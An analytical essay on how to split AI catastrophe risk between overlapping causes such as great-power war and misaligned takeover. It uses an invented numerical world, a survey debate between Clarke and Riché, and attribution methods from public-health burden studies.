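In a March 2023 comment under the published results of the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, Maxime Riché tried to use the survey to set priorities. Riché matched each scenario with the field of work that would make it less likely. At face value, the shares suggested that work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hard version of the alignment problem, and that partial or "naive" alignment work was as important as the hard kind. Riché looked only at importance, meaning how much risk each field addresses. The results were similar in a model where some catastrophes could happen before others.

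Clarke doubted that anyone could draw these conclusions, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work did not match scenarios one to one. Clarke was confident, for example, that certain kinds of cooperation would make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. Clarke also saw little sense in comparing anything as broad as "improving cooperation" with "hard AI alignment", and expected comparisons between specific plans to be much more useful.

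Riché was not fully convinced, and replied that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort across several fields and look for better estimates, but not to discard the survey unless someone has more reliable figures. To Riché, the overlaps seemed "not that big overall", especially between the three takeover scenarios and the war and misuse scenarios. Riché agreed that a more precise model would help, but defended broad comparisons because they take much less work than comparing plans.

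Riché is probably right that few catastrophes fit both the takeover and the war definitions. But the survey's definition of war avoids overlap by counting wartime takeovers under misalignment. In the invented world, it would assign 70 catastrophes to misalignment and 10 to war. Halving the chance of war would still prevent 15 catastrophes, 10 of them takeovers. An analyst who counted only the catastrophes under the war heading would miss two-thirds of the benefit. Clarke's point about cooperation is therefore the stronger objection, and it would hold even if no two scenarios overlapped.

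When a reader, Rob Bensinger, asked whether respondents who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke reported only weak correlations. These correlations measure whether people who gave war a large share also gave, say, misuse a large share. They are not evidence about whether one catastrophe could have both causes, so they do not support Riché.

Riché mainly wanted to know whether the survey puts alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse within a factor of ten of one another in importance. That broad claim still holds when causes overlap. In the invented world, misalignment's share is seven times war's under the proximate cause rule, 2.3 times under the attributable fraction and 1.75 times under presence, all within a factor of ten. The claim that cooperation is half as important as alignment is much less secure, since the choice of rule alone can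 change such a ratio fourfold.

### Interventions that neither heading suggests

Clarke's advice to compare specific plans is easy to follow in the invented world, where every probability is known.

| Change | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Halve the chance of war | 6.5% | 1.5 points |
| Halve the chance of misaligned takeover, in war and peace | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| Both of these | 3.5% | 4.5 points |
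| Remove only the extra takeover risk that war brings | 6% | 2 points |

Halving both removes 4.5 points instead of 5, because the alignment work already prevents half of the 10 takeovers that fewer wars would prevent.

In the last row, the chance of takeover in a war falls from 15 percent to 5 percent, the same as in peacetime. The chance of war and the peacetime risk are unchanged, but the total risk falls by a quarter, more than it would if the chance of war were halved. An analyst who has only the headings "war" and "misalignment" might never consider this option, since the first suggests diplomacy and the second technical research.

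A government could set a minimum testing period that applies in wartime, limit the authority that any new system can receive, or give independent testers a veto that commanders can't override. Existing rules can have exceptions for military emergencies. For example, the 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of "urgent military need". Even a rule without exceptions needs enforcement. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledge that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines.

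An imperfect wartime testing rule that removed three-quarters of the extra danger would reduce risk as much as halving the chance of war. With a perfect rule in place, halving the chance of war through diplomacy would remove only another 0.5 points of risk, although the other reasons to prevent wars would remain.

### Cost and diffuse effort

These figures leave out what each measure costs and whether anyone knows how to achieve it. Suppose the same sum of money could lower either the chance of war by a tenth or the chance of takeover by a twenty-fifth. Spending it on peace would remove 0.3 points of risk and spending it on alignment would remove 0.28, so peace would be the slightly better investment, although war's attributable fraction is less than half of misalignment's.

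Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he roughly estimates the cost-effectiveness of work on a problem by multiplying its importance, its tractability, how neglected it is, and how good the particular opportunity is. Risk shares affect only the estimate of importance. Ord thinks some opportunities can be a hundred times better than others, which would matter far more than the choice of rule, which changes war's share by a factor of four.

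Ord also worries that thinking in terms of risk factors could make the field much larger but its effort "too diffuse", so that it loses the focus on specific, neglected dangers that made it valuable. Better education might lower existential risk, for instance, but many people already support it for other reasons. Ord guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to existential risk this century, but he finds it reasonable to think that one more marcher makes little difference when a million are already on the streets.

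He also gives the opposing argument, that without the idea of risk factors, people who work on existential risk are "too insular" and think about each danger in isolation. The invented world supports this, because someone who considered only final causes there would overlook the quarter of the risk that exists because war makes takeovers more likely.

Ord's worry is a good reason not to fund everything that relates to a risk factor, but it does not justify leaving risk factors out of the estimates. The worry also applies less to wartime testing rules than to general efforts to improve relations between great powers, because an auditor could check whether officials followed the rules.

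### Formats that show the overlap

An estimator can show the overlap in a table with war on one axis and misalignment on the other. The table for the invented world would look like this.

| | Needed misalignment | Did not need misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Needed war | 2 points | 1 point |
| Did not need war | 5 points | 0 points |

Readers can work out most of the other shares from the table. The top row sums to war's attributable fraction, 3 of the 8 points, and splitting the joint cell equally gives the Shapley shares. Only the presence rule requires another number, the risk of takeovers that happen during a war but that peace would not have prevented.

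In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7 percent of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5 percent to chewing betel quid (a stimulant) alone, 27.1 percent to the two together and 34.7 percent to neither. They point out that ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6 percent of the deaths. Reporting only the 18.5 percent would leave out more than half of that benefit.

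An estimator who has room for only one share can at least briefly state the rule behind it. *Regional Heterogeneity in Ischemic Heart Disease and Ischemic Stroke Burden in Europe* explains in one sentence that the researchers did not add up the fractions for individual risks because the risks may overlap. For AI, the statement should also give the end date, whether military rivalry counts as war, and what the estimator assumes would happen without the war.

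The sentence "War accounts for a quarter of AI risk" gives the Shapley share, but its wording would fit any of the four rules. A precise version would be: "We estimate that without great-power war, the risk of an AI catastrophe this century would be 5 percent instead of 8. Two of those 3 points are takeovers by misaligned systems, which our 7-point estimate for misalignment also includes." This is much longer, but its readers are unlikely to add 3 and 7.

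An estimator who does not want to choose a rule could report the range across rules, which is 12.5 to 50 percent for war and 75 to 87.5 percent for misalignment. This range should be separate from the usual uncertainty interval, because better evidence would not narrow it.

### Separate lists for causes and risk factors

Health researchers avoid some of these problems by keeping two sets of estimates. The Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates, estimates how much health people lose to each disease, injury and risk factor. Under IHME's *Global Burden of Diseases, Injuries, and Risk Factors Study (GBD) Protocol* (2024), the list of causes has no overlaps or gaps, and deaths by underlying cause must add up to all deaths. Deaths attributable to risk factors such as smoking are estimated separately.

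Estimates of the disease burden from different risk factors overlap. In *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), behavioural risks account for 28.9 percent of the global disease burden (years lost to early death plus years lived in poor health), metabolic risks such as high blood pressure for 18.1 percent, and environmental and occupational risks for 16.0 percent. These shares add up to 63 percent, but the study's estimate for all risk factors together is 45.5 percent.

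The same condition can appear under different names on the list of causes and the list of risk factors. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* attributes all diabetes to high blood sugar by definition. Diabetes is on the list of causes and high blood sugar is on the list of risk factors, which causes no double counting as long as nobody adds the two lists together. IHME also publishes a breakdown of the diseases through which each risk factor causes harm.

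Someone estimating AI risk could do the same. If hurried deployment explains all the takeovers that needed a war, the two lists for the invented world would be as follows.

| Cause | Points of risk | Risk factor | Points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 7 | War | 3 |
| Human action in war | 1 | Hurried deployment | 2 |
| Total | 8 | Both factors together | 3 |

War appears on both lists, so the estimator no longer has to decide whether it is a source or a factor. But the lists should appear side by side, because a reader who saw only the list of causes would attribute 1 point to war instead of 3.

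The combined figure for the risk factors also matters, because readers can't calculate it from the separate ones. Saloni Dattani warns in Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) that if two factors have attributable fractions of 50 and 30 percent, unexplained causes do not necessarily account for the other 20 percent.

### The case against more cells

Most of these formats require more numbers from estimators, and there is little evidence for the existing numbers. Clarke and colleagues required an hour of thought about each scenario, which many researchers may never have given to wartime takeovers. A new cell for wartime takeovers would therefore probably get fewer and less considered answers.

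Formulas that fill in the cells automatically can hide this problem. Lee and Wu start with five attributable fractions for oesophageal cancer, which add up to 115.8 percent, and divide the deaths among 32 combinations of factors. The cell for all five factors gets 0.03 percent. The formula assumes that people's exposures to the factors are unrelated and that the factors multiply one another's effects, and Lee and Wu acknowledge that their assumptions are difficult to check. The same formula, applied to war and misalignment in the invented world, would put 32.8 percent of catastrophes in the joint cell instead of 25 percent, and 7.8 percent in the cell for neither cause, which should be empty.

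IHME's protocol answers the objection by treating an uncertain estimate as better than none, because people often take a missing estimate to mean that a condition does no harm. Similarly, a reader who finds no figure for joint cases of AI risk will probably add up the figures for each heading, which assumes there are no joint cases. But IHME can fill gaps with data from other countries and years, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

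*Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* rates the evidence for 211 links between a risk factor and a disease from one to five stars. It gives 131 of these links one or two stars, meaning the evidence is weak, and recalculates the disease burden using only the stronger links. Someone estimating AI risk, with far less data, could similarly label the joint cell as weakly supported and report war's contribution both with it (3 points) and without it (1 point).

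The objection is strongest against long lists of causes, which have more combinations than any panel could consider. With only war and misalignment, an estimator who has an attributable figure for each needs one more number, the size of the overlap. If experts refuse to guess it, the estimator can still publish limits on the combined risk. For example, if 7 points are attributable to misalignment and 3 to war, the two causes together account for between 7 and 10 points.
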